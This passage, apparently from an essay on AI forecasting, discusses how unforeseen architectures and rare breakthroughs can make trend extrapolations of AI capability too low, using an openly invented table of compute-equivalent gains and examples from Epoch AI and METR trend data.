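All of these methods extrapolate from causes already at work. A new design as important as the transformer could make any of their forecasts too low, and the experiments that might reveal such a design are easy to misread. For example, a new design might only match today's transformers at 10^19 FLOP, but have an advantage that grows with compute as roughly the 0.39th power, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM appears to have done in small models.

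| Training compute of the new design (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.17 |
| 10^18 | 0.41 |
| 10^19 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 6 |
| 10^23 | 36 |
| 10^26 | 540 |

A researcher who tried the new design at 10^18 FLOP would find it less than half as efficient as a transformer and might well drop it. At the scale of the largest current runs, it would add about 25 ECI points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The numbers are invented and the extrapolation is long, but a design with a much smaller exponent could also do worse than a transformer at small scale and better at large scale.

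In the first three rows, the gain rises about 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, even while the new design performs worse than the old one. Researchers who compare designs across several scales could therefore identify a promising one before it overtakes the existing design. But they would have to tune both designs well at every scale, because a single bad setting at one end of the range, like dropout in the small LSTMs, could create or hide a difference in slope.

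Forecasters in 2017 had little of this evidence. The transformer's compute savings in translation looked useful but not revolutionary. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design does not make the scaling curve steeper, and anyone who applied this conclusion would have expected the transformer's advantage to stay the same size as models grew.

Forecasters probably do not need to foresee particular inventions. The long-run trends cover years in which researchers introduced the transformer, corrected the balance between model size and training text, and trained models to reason. The trends therefore already include the average contribution of such advances, and adding extra progress for the next one would count it twice. Greenblatt's observation that much larger training runs in 2025 brought no very large jumps also suggests that even major changes tend to arrive in several smaller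 steps.

Ge and colleagues accept this reading of METR's trend but see it as a weakness, because extending the line means predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving, which nothing guarantees. They proved a simple version of this for several technologies that multiply one another's effects, each following an S-curve with its inflection point at a different time. Growth is exponential at first, slows as each technology matures, and stops after the last. With three such technologies, the logarithmic growth rate falls in steps from three to two to one and then to roughly zero. The total doesn't look close to a plateau until no new technologies remain.

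Averaging also works poorly when large advances are rare. The three named above came over about 14 years, or one every four to five years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any three-year period is a little under half. A three-year forecast based on the average will usually be too high if none comes and too low if one does. Three cases are too few to establish the rate, and another researcher might count different ones.

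Reasoning models show how large the error can be. Extending Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, at about 6 points a year, would have given a best score of about 146 in November 2026, but the actual score was 174. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a smaller error: a line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year. Its data cover a longer period, including the faster gains before GPT-4, and the test covers only one year.

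Epoch AI's 90% interval for reasoning models, 164 to 174, accounts for errors in the scores and the scatter of past models around a straight line, but not for the chance that the trend will change. A forecaster who takes that chance seriously should widen the interval in both directions, because a new method could speed up progress or a shortage of chips could slow it.
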